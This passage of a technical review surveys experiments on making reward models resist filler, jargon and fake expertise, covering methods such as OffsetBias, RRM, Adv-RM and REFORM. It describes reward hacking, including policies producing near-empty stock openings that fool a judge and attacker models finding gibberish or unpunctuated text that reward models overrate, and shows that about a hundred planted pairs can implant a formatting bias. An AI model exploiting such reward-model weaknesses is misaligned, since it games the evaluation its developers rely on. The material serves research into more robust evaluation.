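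| Jargon | 1,000 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | 1,000 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. A combined run with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness gave similar improvements and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

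Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero, and the one for jargon is less impressive than it looks. After the repair, the reward models preferred the jargon-heavy version in about 22% of pairs, close to the 21% for people. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the models and people disagreed, fell from above 50% but was still above 33%. Two judges who chose jargon at these rates independently would disagree on 33.5% of pairs. The reward models had therefore learned how often people prefer jargon, but there is no sign that they had learned to identify the pairs in which people prefer it. Always picking the plainer version would have disagreed with people on only 21% of pairs.

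The length result fits the same explanation. If every changed verdict went from the longer version to the shorter one, the 15.2-point fall in skew and 3.4-point fall in miscalibration mean that about 9 points of the changes agreed with people and 6 points went against them. People preferred the shorter version in two thirds of pairs, so switching randomly chosen verdicts to the shorter version would have done about as well. The repair seems to have acted as a uniform penalty on length, which helps only to the extent that people generally dislike long answers. It was also incomplete, since the repaired models still chose the longer version in about 45% of pairs, compared with 34% for people. The researchers capped training inputs at 512 tokens, so the reward models may never have seen the ends of the longest rewritten answers.

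Penalizing a feature uniformly can make a reward model worse if the model did not already overvalue that feature. Before training on the new pairs, the reward models preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers somewhat less often than people did. The new pairs lowered both rates, and miscalibration rose slightly, although the increases are within the margin of error.

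GPT-4o wrote the rejected answers for training and both versions of each test pair, following the same rewriting instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn to penalize the kind of jargon GPT-4o adds when asked. Jargon that a policy learns to use because it raises the reward might look different.

### Wrong answers in a good style

In the jargon pairs, the rejected answer was worse to begin with, but nobody had made it false. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built rejected answers that are closer to fake expertise. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but it struggled to make them hard enough to catch. They then asked only for errors and let the polish come from the model that wrote them. This produced 8,504 pairs of two kinds:

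- In 3,062 pairs, GPT-4 wrote a good answer to a similar but different question, while the chosen answer, from a weaker model or an existing dataset, addressed the real one.
- In 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a planted fault, such as a false fact or a missing step. One example describes the kookaburra accurately except for making it a native of Korea.

The researchers discarded the pairs that two existing judges both got right. This and other quality checks removed about 60% of what they had generated.

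They trained a second model on the new pairs and some of the original ones, then blended its weights with those of the existing reward model to avoid erasing its earlier training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%, mostly because accuracy on the hard chat questions rose from 65.1% to 80.7%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%.

Results were mixed on a set of hand-made test cases for particular biases. The reward model got 7 of 17 length cases right before the repair and 14 afterwards. The cases most relevant to fake expertise test for what the paper calls concreteness bias, giving more credit to an answer because it has citations, figures or complex terms. The original model already got all 14 of these right, so the repair could not raise the score, and the repaired model missed one. On questions where the wrong answer repeats something familiar, such as the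 usual meaning of an idiom, the score fell from 11 of 12 to 7 of 12. The figures are rough because there are so few cases, but this last drop is large enough to take seriously.

Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counter-examples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and they advise using it only alongside other preference data. In their pairs, GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers and various models wrote the chosen ones, so a reward model could do well by penalising GPT-4's style rather than factual errors. Park and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the improvement.

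### Answers borrowed from other prompts

The *RRM* method, from Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes rejected answers from other prompts, so no one has to write or even name a fault. It labels an answer to the original prompt as better than a borrowed one, even if that answer lost its original comparison, and labels two borrowed answers a tie. If labellers had favoured bold text, for example, bold text would now also appear in many losing answers.

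The researchers started with 700,000 pairs, from which they could make about 14 times as many new ones. Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so the researchers scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the total to 2.4 million pairs.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM |
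|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The effect on filler is clearest in the policies. After DPO training on the ordinary reward model's choices, a policy's answers averaged 2,416 characters, compared with 1,723 after training on the new reward model's choices. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Answers that were almost 30% shorter therefore did slightly better even before the adjustment, which suggests that much of the missing text was filler.

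In another test, the researchers deliberately introduced a fault by adding a stock opening phrase to a tenth of the chosen answers before training. When the resulting reward models picked the best of many answers, the one trained with borrowed answers chose answers with the phrase less often.

The method should work on any feature that can be recognised without reading the prompt, such as length, formatting, stock phrases or a generally scholarly tone. It is less clear whether it would work on on-topic falsehoods. In the toy model, the ties alone would solve the problem. If two off-topic answers differ only in tone and are labelled a tie, w_e must be zero, which leaves the full 1.39 for substance. But a real reward model can instead learn to ignore tone in off-topic answers and still reward it in on-topic ones, because none of the added pairs compares two answers to the same question. The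 falsely expert road-salt answer is entirely about road salt, so it would score higher than every borrowed answer.

In practice the ties contributed little, since a policy trained without them did almost as well. The fall in reasoning accuracy also fits this limit, because the wrong answers in that category are usually on topic. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that surface features affect mathematics and code less. The fall may also be specific to their dataset, since reasoning accuracy rose from 91.2% to 94.4% when Srivastava and colleagues used the same method on UltraFeedback with a standard Bradley-Terry reward model.

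Srivastava and colleagues ran that test to compare it with their own method, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash improves or damages one real quality of an answer at a time. The resulting pairs include on-topic answers that differ in accuracy. Their method scored 95.7% on reasoning and 84.1% on safety, compared with 73.1% on safety for borrowed answers. On hard chat questions, however, borrowed answers did better, by 69.2% to 65.8%. The method also depends on the model that writes the damaged answers, which must know the subject well enough to introduce a real error. When the weaker open model Gemma 3 27B did the writing, the method's lead in average RewardBench accuracy shrank from about 5 points to under 3 for a reward model that is given both answers together.

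### Near-empty answers as negatives

Some rejected answers are faulty because they have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this problem appeared when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them. Unlike a pairwise reward model, this judge took the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer as input, and output whether the two answers matched.

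For the repair, the researchers started with an existing set of 160,000 labelled examples. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. Because these sentences usually restate the task, the researchers labelled them all as incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined data. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 examples but without the added incorrect answers, is a good control.

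| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Near-empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 near-empty negatives | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Training on ordinary labels prevented most of the false acceptances, and adding the targeted negatives prevented most of the rest. The improvement also extended beyond the training examples. The researchers kept the test answers out of the negatives, and the test included bare punctuation and openings in other languages, whereas the negatives were complete opening sentences. A larger model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was not safer and accepted 0.8% of the test answers on average.

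The negatives did little harm to ordinary judging. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on a benchmark of answers with known references and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on its harder version. Agreement with human verdicts barely changed.

The new negatives worked against the most extreme kind of filler, but the task was unusually favourable. The judge could compare each response with a correct reference answer, which a near-empty response plainly fails to match. A correct result surrounded by three paragraphs of padding would still match the reference answer, and the new negatives would not train the judge to reject it.

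### Testing the chosen answer instead

A chosen answer may also have won for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues designed *DynaCF*, a reweighting method, to find such cases without adding rejected answers. It uses fixed rules to make plainer versions of the chosen answer, stripping headings and bullet points, cutting repetition and neutralising confident phrases, but leaving numbers, equations and working code unchanged. During training, the current reward model scores these versions against the unchanged rejected answer, and the change in the chosen answer's lead determines the pair's weight.

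Suppose the chosen answer leads by 1.5 before the edit and by 0.9 after it. The change of 0.6 reduces the pair's weight from 1 to 0.4. If the lead disappears, the method adds a further penalty, but no weight can fall below 0.1.

The researchers trained two reward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the HelpSteer3 preference data. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which is designed to mislead the model, the smaller model rose only to the level of guessing, while the larger one improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. Performance on easy pairs barely changed, and average scores on two general benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 2.6 points. Training took about 12% more computation.

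The researchers also tried adding the plainer versions as extra training pairs, with the edited chosen answer still labelled the winner. As they gave these pairs more weight, the average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 73.8%. This is compatible with the gains from rewritten rejected answers. The reward model can learn from these pairs that a good answer can win without decoration, but the pairs include no answer that is rejected because of its decoration. The editing rules may also have cut useful content from some answers.

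Reweighting can reduce the influence of a misleading pair, but it cannot add a comparison that the dataset lacks, such as one between a plain, correct answer and one that fakes expertise. The method also ignores surface features of rejected answers, a gap that the paper acknowledges.

### Implanting a preference with a hundred pairs

A small number of bad pairs might create a preference, since a thousand pairs can weaken one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested whether this happens with bold text and lists. They removed answers containing the format being tested from about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, then added a few pairs that labelled a formatted answer as chosen and an otherwise identical plain answer as rejected. After training a reward model on each mixture, they measured how often it preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs. A model with no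 preference would score 50%.

| Pairs added | Share of the data | Prefers lists | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About a hundred pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists. The toy model helps explain why so few were needed, since only pairs that differ in a feature can determine its weight. After the clean-up, the other pairs contained almost no evidence about lists that could offset the new ones. Removing a fault that thousands of existing labels support would probably take more pairs than creating this one did. Like skew, these percentages don't measure the size of the gap in scores, but the gap was large enough that policies trained on the biased reward models used more bold text and lists than before.

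The experiment shows that a small, clean set of pairs can have a large effect on a reward model. If 500 rewritten answers also share an accidental feature, such as a particular model's phrasing, the reward model may learn to penalise that feature just as quickly as the intended fault.

Deleting the biased data is a poor substitute for adding better pairs. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists, the reward model showed almost no preference for either, but this removed 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy on hard chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They got better results by giving the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalising any correlation between the quality score and the number of formatting marks. The preference for either format was then 53% or less, and accuracy on hard chat questions was 72.8%. This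 method needs a feature that a program can count, such as bold text, so it cannot be applied to fake expertise.

### Faults outside the new pairs

The same paper tested whether the OffsetBias repair also corrected faults that its designers had not considered. The reward model scored 200 pairs for each format before and after the repair. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The repair was aimed at errors, and the pairs it added did not explicitly address lists.

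The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues audited were all trained on the Skywork collection, which already included OffsetBias and its thousands of polished but wrong rejected answers. Their preferences still differed from people's on more than half of the vagueness and jargon pairs. The models might have done worse without the OffsetBias data, but it clearly had not made them generally resistant to empty or showy writing.

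Methods that don't start from a list of surface faults did better. Srivastava and colleagues tested their reward model on 23 kinds of edit that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant insertions. The model had not trained on any of these edits, and it did best on 21 of them. A version trained without the ties, only on improved and damaged answers, was less robust. The near-empty negatives also worked on openings that were not in the training data, though all of those answers had the same obvious defect.

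So new training pairs correct a wider range of errors when they show what a good answer contains than when they show what a particular bad answer looks like. But a designer still has to choose which qualities to degrade in the rejected answers, which is why some researchers instead use programs to search for a reward model's errors.

### Good answers that look like the fault

None of these experiments directly measured how reward models score correct answers that need technical language. The jargon tests used short general questions and lay judges, so a reward model that penalised all technical terms would have looked like an improvement. Stable RewardBench averages are only weak evidence against this problem, because a broad average could easily hide a drop in accuracy on specialist questions. The warning signs are small and indirect. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell after both RRM and OffsetBias,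 and agreement with people about structure got worse.

A fair test would need pairs in which the good and bad answers sound equally expert. *HARVE* (2026) introduced such a benchmark, with 1,203 matched pairs from professional and general subjects. Each bad answer keeps the good one's length, structure and register but contains one planted fault, such as fake or unsupported authority. For the legal questions, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the good answers. Marking down legal terminology would not help a reward model pick the better answer, because both answers contain it. *HARVE* uses the pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly to edit the model's last layer, but the same benchmark could show whether a reward model retrained on jargon-filled rejected answers had learned to detect false authority or only to penalize technical words.

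Training data needs the same balance, which the toy model got from pairs of correct answers, one plain and one expert. The 250 ordinary pairs in the jargon experiment could have provided it only by chance, because nobody selected them for good technical answers. The improved answers of Srivastava and colleagues provide it more deliberately. When a language model makes an answer more accurate or complete, it often adds detail and precise terms, and in those pairs the more detailed answer is the preferred one.

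## Training experiments that search for the reward model's own errors

A developer who writes faults by hand can repair only the ones that come to mind. The alternative is to search for bad answers that a particular reward model scores too highly, whatever is wrong with them, and add those as rejected answers. Methods of this kind share a loop:

1. A program searches for answers that the reward model may overrate.
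2. A person or another model checks that each answer really is bad.
3. The developer pairs it with a better answer to the same prompt and labels the found answer as rejected.
4. The developer retrains the reward model on the old and new pairs.
5. The search runs again on the retrained model, until it stops finding much.

The second step is the weak one because good answers also get high scores. A high score therefore can't show that the reward model has made a mistake, and labelling a good answer as an error would teach the model to penalise good work.

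### Adv-RM: a second reward model as the check

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target and a second opinion. If the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker earns

target's score − λ · second model's score

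and an answer below that average always earns less. The researchers put both reward models on the same scale and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the attacker gains most from text that the second model scores very low. With λ at 10 and some invented scores, the attacker would earn these rewards on the road-salt question:

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
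|---|---|---|---|
| Random words in the middle | 1 | −3 | 31 |
| Falsely expert, only the target fooled | 1 | −1 | 11 |
| Falsely expert, both fooled | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Expert and correct | 1 | 1 | −9 |

If both reward models score a fake expert answer as highly as a correct one, the attacker gets no more reward for the fake than for the correct answer, and training steers it away from both answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss errors shared by all the reward models. Fake expertise may well be one of these errors. If labellers fell for an expert tone, a second reward model trained on the same labels would learn the same preference for it. In one of the paper's two settings, the two reward models were trained on the same data and differed only in its order.

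The second model's low score also allows the developer to label the pair without a human. The researchers tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. Disagreement between the two smaller models was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary answers, with a correlation of −0.05, but the correlation was strongly negative among the attacker's answers, at −0.70. Adv-RM therefore keeps an attacker's answer only if the disagreement is far above the usual level. The chosen answer is an ordinary one that the target model scores above average for that prompt. It doesn't have to be excellent, because the rejected answer is very bad.

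The researchers also attacked three leading reward models. Four annotators judged whether the answer the attack had found really was worse, using about 50 pairs for each attack and without knowing which method had produced each pair. Two language models judged a larger set.

| Reward model attacked | What it overrated | Success according to people | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
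| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The faults were specific to each reward model, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Few designers would have thought to test for missing punctuation. None of the three faults is fake expertise, though repeating the prompt is a crude kind of filler.

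To repair the reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the ordinary preference data and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They then trained policies against the repaired model, and according to the judges, these policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with *RRM*, a method in which the reward model learns from borrowed answers. Peak quality improved less than stability did. In the setting with the simulated human, the best policy was only slightly better than before.

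Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose by almost three points on hard chat questions and fell by about one on ordinary chat, much as it did after the repairs with hand-written faults and borrowed answers. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the attacker's answers are not very diverse.

### REFORM: the reward model steers the writing

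Adv-RM requires training an attacker. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), instead uses the reward model to select the words as an answer is generated. It searches for two kinds of error: a good answer that scores below the pair's rejected answer, and a bad answer that scores above the chosen one.

To find an overrated bad answer, the method first trains a policy on preference pairs with the labels swapped, so that it tends to write the kind of answer labellers rejected. At each step, the reward model scores the text so far with each of the policy's five most likely next tokens added. The method then picks a token based on that score and a term meant to keep the text fluent. To find an underrated good answer, it starts from a policy trained on the correct labels and picks tokens that lower the score. Considering ten or more tokens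 at each step exposed more overrated answers but made them less readable.

The experiments used two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH, with 42,537 training pairs, and BeaverTails, with about 75,000. The researchers made variants only for the 5% of pairs that the reward model already separated most confidently, reasoning that these pairs influence training most. This rule would tend to leave out pairs with close scores, such as a plain answer and a convincing fake.

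Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each set, that is about three more mistakes on HH and nine more on BeaverTails, which could be chance. The researchers got the 67.0% by training from scratch on the old and new pairs together. When they instead fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, about what guessing would give.

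REFORM tests robustness by altering preferred answers and checking whether they still beat the rejected ones. The alterations are padding the answer and repeating, misspelling or capitalising harmful words. REFORM's repaired models lost fewer of these comparisons on average than models trained the ordinary way or with *RRM*, though they did slightly worse on capitals. "Robust to verbosity" here means that a preferred answer still wins after it is padded. That is reasonable if the rejected answer is harmful, but it isn't the same as learning to mark padding down, and it could even make a reward model more tolerant of filler.

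The new pairs raise the same worry. In one example, a user asks what to put in somebody's shampoo bottle as a prank. The rejected answer suggests dirt, cat litter or crushed vitamins. The variant that REFORM labels as better is a rambling refusal with broken spelling. The reward model scored the refusal −3.56 and the rejected answer 0.73, and the repair teaches it to reverse that order. This is defensible as training on safety, but it teaches the reward model almost the opposite of what it should learn about filler. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that a policy won't learn to write like this as long as its starting version doesn't, because the KL penalty keeps it close to that version during training. But the penalty only limits such drift and doesn't rule it out.

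They compared the original and repaired reward models in three uses, mainly on BeaverTails, with Gemini rating how harmful the resulting answers were:

- When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the picks were slightly less harmful and just as readable.
- After PPO, the policy's answers were less harmful and about as readable. Their wording was slightly more varied and their meaning slightly less so.
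- For DPO, the reward model labelled pairs of fresh answers. The policy trained on them was also less harmful, with slightly less variety on both measures.

The repair therefore did no obvious damage, and it probably made answers less harmful. None of these measures would detect an answer that is harmless and fluent but empty. The PPO run also stopped early, before the point where over-optimisation is most likely to appear.

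### RewardExplainer: put the fault into words first

Adv-RM and REFORM produce bad answers without explaining what is wrong with them. The explainer that He and colleagues trained for *RewardExplainer* works the other way round, proposing in words what a reward model responds to, so that they can test each proposal by adding and removing the behaviour. To turn this into a repair, they ran the explainer on 50 scored pairs for each of three reward models. They kept an explanation only if the scores moved as predicted in both directions and the reward model had disagreed with the human label on that pair. GPT-5.5 merged what was left. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the result was six superficial behaviours:

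- padding;
- polished, prestigious language;
- repeating the user's own context;
- broadening the scope beyond the question;
- assertive wording;
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

The first two resemble filler and the surface style of fake expertise. In the researchers' example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." As with the jargon edits of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the grander version is no less true. The explainer had trained partly on edited pairs from that earlier audit, so it did not discover padding and prestige independently of what people had already listed.

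For each behaviour, the researchers sampled 500 pairs from the Skywork collection and had GPT-4o write the behaviour into the rejected answer. They then used GPT-4o again to check that the chosen answer was still better and that only the rejected answer showed the behaviour. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 pairs remained after this check and a length limit, about a quarter of the 3,000 that six behaviours would supply. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned the reward model on the mixture. They also trained a control model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

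RewardHackBench is the set of matched good and bad answers from *HARVE*, and JudgeBiasBench comes from Zhou and colleagues' work on judges. JudgeBench measures general ability. Each cell gives accuracy before fine-tuning, then after fine-tuning on ordinary pairs, then after fine-tuning with half the pairs targeted.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
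| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2%, 74.8%, 77.8% | 62.6%, 65.1%, 70.4% | 58.6%, 59.4%, 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2%, 76.2%, 78.7% | 69.0%, 70.1%, 74.5% | 63.5%, 61.6%, 62.2% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9%, 77.6%, 78.0% | 75.8%, 76.4%, 76.6% | 70.7%, 71.5%, 70.3% |

On RewardHackBench, the control, which used ordinary pairs alone, produced more than half of the improvement in every row. The targeted pairs added at most three points there, and four to five points on JudgeBiasBench for the two older reward models. They added almost nothing for the newest one, whose developers had already curated its data heavily. In RewardHackBench's style category, which seems closest to prestigious language, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any of the three models.

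One of the six behaviours, stating uncertainty precisely, is also a doubtful target. Such statements are a fault when the writer invents the numbers, but a good answer to the accuracy question would mention the variation of about two points that the user had described. A reward model that sees such statements only in rejected answers may learn to penalise honest caution, which the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested already undervalued.

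*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) also uses a language model to propose and refine descriptions of possible biases. It reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. Of the biases found by these searches, the preference for hallucinated content is the closest to rewarding fake expertise. The paper focuses on finding biases, so it doesn't show whether new training pairs would remove that preference.

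### Who certifies that an answer is worse?

Each method needs evidence that the labels on its new pairs are correct. Adv-RM relies on a low score from a second reward model, and REFORM relies on the answer having been written by a policy trained on swapped labels. RewardExplainer rewrites an answer that labellers had already rejected and uses GPT-4o to confirm that the rewrite is still worse. Any of this evidence is usually enough for text with random words in the middle, and a non-expert could check the result.

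The automatic checks are not fully reliable. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the Nemotron 70B model, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool judges too. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini and GPT-4 to check samples of REFORM's variants for harmfulness, not quality, and collected no new human labels. Their method also inherits any confusion in the original data. In one of their examples, both the chosen and the rejected answer explain how to steal personal data, so the chosen answer is undesirable even if the pair is labelled correctly.

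Fake expertise is much harder to confirm than filler because someone has to know the subject or look it up. Both crowdworkers and judge models often miss fake expertise.

Repeating the loop makes a mediocre checker more harmful. Suppose a search returns 1,000 answers full of expert language, of which 700 are fake, and the checker judges 80% of both kinds correctly. It marks 560 fakes and 60 good answers as bad, so about 10% of its "bad" labels are wrong. If the repair works, perhaps only 100 of the next 1,000 answers are fake. The same checker then marks 80 fakes and 180 good answers as bad, so about 69% of its "bad" labels are wrong. Training on those labels would teach the reward model to penalise real expertise. The checker is almost never wrong about gibberish, which may be part of why Adv-RM could run for two rounds safely.

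The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on shared hallucinations unless something outside the loop, such as human preference data, corrects them. For fake expertise, the correction would have to come from specialists. This might be affordable, since Adv-RM did best with about 1,000 pairs, and a chemist spending ten minutes on each answer could check 1,000 answers in about 167 hours.

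Training pairs take less labelling work if they are built so that the better answer is already known. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edit an answer, either at random or guided by the reward model, and penalise the reward model whenever the edited version outscores the original. The edits scramble characters, swap words or insert an unrelated sentence, so nobody has to judge the result. The same rule would suit filler, since adding three empty sentences to an answer never improves it. It would suit fake expertise only if someone put a real error into an answer known to be correct, as Srivastava and colleagues did.

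### Coverage, cost and realism

Searching finds errors that nobody listed, but not necessarily more of the ones that matter. Tamber and colleagues measured how well training a reward model against one kind of edit protects it against others. On 100 prompts, they edited rejected answers for up to 512 steps to see whether the edited answers could score higher than the chosen one.

| Edit | Success before repair | Success after combined training |
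|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's internals | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |

In a different test, inserting unrelated sentences into good answers raised the score in only 2.3% of cases before the repair and 0.03% after it, so reward models seldom give higher scores for off-topic filler. Combining several kinds of training generally worked best, but no method gave complete protection. Policies usually write natural-looking text, and the most natural-looking edits still succeeded almost every time, although they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49.

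Searching for errors usually takes more resources than writing chosen faults into rejected answers, which needs one call to a rewriting model for each pair and perhaps another to check it. With two rounds of Adv-RM, the whole procedure took 672 hours on A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary training. He and colleagues trained most of their explainers in about three and a half hours on one chip, but they also paid for thousands of rewrites by commercial models. REFORM writes its variants without commercial models but has to train reward models from scratch. A developer who already knows that padding or needless jargon is the problem can fix it more directly by writing it into rejected answers. Searching is more useful for finding errors the developer doesn't know about.

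The errors that Adv-RM finds are not much like those an ordinary policy makes. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as long as was optimal. Only about 8% of its answers fooled the reward model by the test's definition. Most were still good answers with small quirks such as too much formatting. A policy's ordinary failures are therefore milder than gibberish, and probably closer to padding.

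Unrealistic negatives can still help, since the policies trained against Adv-RM's repaired models stayed stable for longer. Tamber and colleagues likewise found that policies trained on a reward model hardened with scrambled text moved less far from their starting point. A Gemini judge preferred those policies' answers in 46.3% of comparisons, against 42.6% for policies trained on the ordinary reward model. The reason is unclear, but the new pairs may lower the scores of strange text in general. That would keep policies from drifting towards such text, but it would not make the reward model any better at judging fluent nonsense.

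The most realistic way to search for a reward model's errors is to train a policy against it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over several rounds. In each round they trained a policy with PPO, collected pairs of its latest answers to 1,000 prompts, labelled them and retrained the reward model. Over-optimisation declined from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Restarting the policy from its original version each time was also safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

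The models were very small, with a policy of 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people. This removes the certification problem, because its labels are correct by definition. With real labellers, a policy that had learned to sound expert would produce pairs in which both answers sound expert, and the loop would correct the fault only as far as the labellers could distinguish real expertise from fake.

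Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to certify success. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the repaired reward model, or picking the best of many answers from each, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. While He and colleagues trained no policy on their repaired models, Bukharin and colleagues did. They found little growth in length but relied on other models to judge quality. Neither study shows whether a policy trained on a repaired reward model would invent fewer facts.

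## Experiments that change the labelling instructions

The repairs described so far gave the reward model new answers to learn from. A developer can also keep the answers and change how labellers judge them, for instance by asking for a separate correctness rating or requiring a web search before the verdict. In the toy model, better instructions would raise the share of labellers who prefer the plain, correct answer to the falsely expert one. The experiments below test parts of this idea, but none measures that share.

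### One overall verdict or separate ratings

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gives each answer an overall score and separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. In 2024 Ivison and colleagues built 60,908 preference pairs from the overall scores and the same number from the average of the separate ratings. They trained one copy of a 13-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. The model's average score across six groups of benchmarks was 56.8 before this training, 60.3 after training on the overall scores and 61.0 after training on the separate ratings. Reasoning gained most from the separate ratings (2.1 points), followed by truthfulness and instruction-following (1.7 each).

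This comparison is controlled because the prompts, pool of answers, labeller and training method stayed the same. But 0.7 points is a small difference that chance variation between training runs could explain. An average of four ratings is also less noisy than a single score, so the gain may have come from asking GPT-4 four times rather than from naming the four qualities. Averaging four overall scores would have tested this.

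In the same study, training on 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, whose annotators rated each quality separately, gave an average score of 58.0. Training on 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF, whose labellers gave overall verdicts, gave 58.1. This comparison is not controlled, because the prompts, answers and labellers also differed. Cutting HH-RLHF to 60,908 pairs only lowered its score to 57.8, so most of its extra pairs added very little, whatever the labelling method.

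Separate ratings still need a rule for combining them. For HelpSteer, Ivison and colleagues left out verbosity and averaged the other four ratings, which gave complexity as much weight as correctness. This could favour fake expertise, as some invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 show.

| Road-salt answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
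| Plain and correct | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Falsely expert, labeller did not check | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Falsely expert, labeller checked | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |

The labeller who did not check had some doubts about the falsely expert answer, but the answer still won because of its complexity. A separate box for correctness helps only if the labeller can check whether the answer is correct.

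*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels and HelpSteer's averaged ratings with an independent reward model's scores, and found that both often disagreed with the reward model. Labels on code, where faults are easier to see, agreed with it more often. The disagreement does not show which was right, since the reward model may also miss some faults.

Developers still use separate ratings for each quality, now mostly from language models. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) used two models, one of them GPT-6.1-Sol, to rate 20,000 answers on five qualities, producing 100,000 training targets. Two strong models should make fewer errors than GPT-4 alone, although both could still overrate answers with invented citations.

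### Ratings and direct choices for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, collected both ratings and direct choices for the same answers. Annotators first rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked one of seven options: either answer was slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid. Last, they wrote a justification. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look for small differences. After removing disputed and evenly balanced cases, they had 7,118 pairs.

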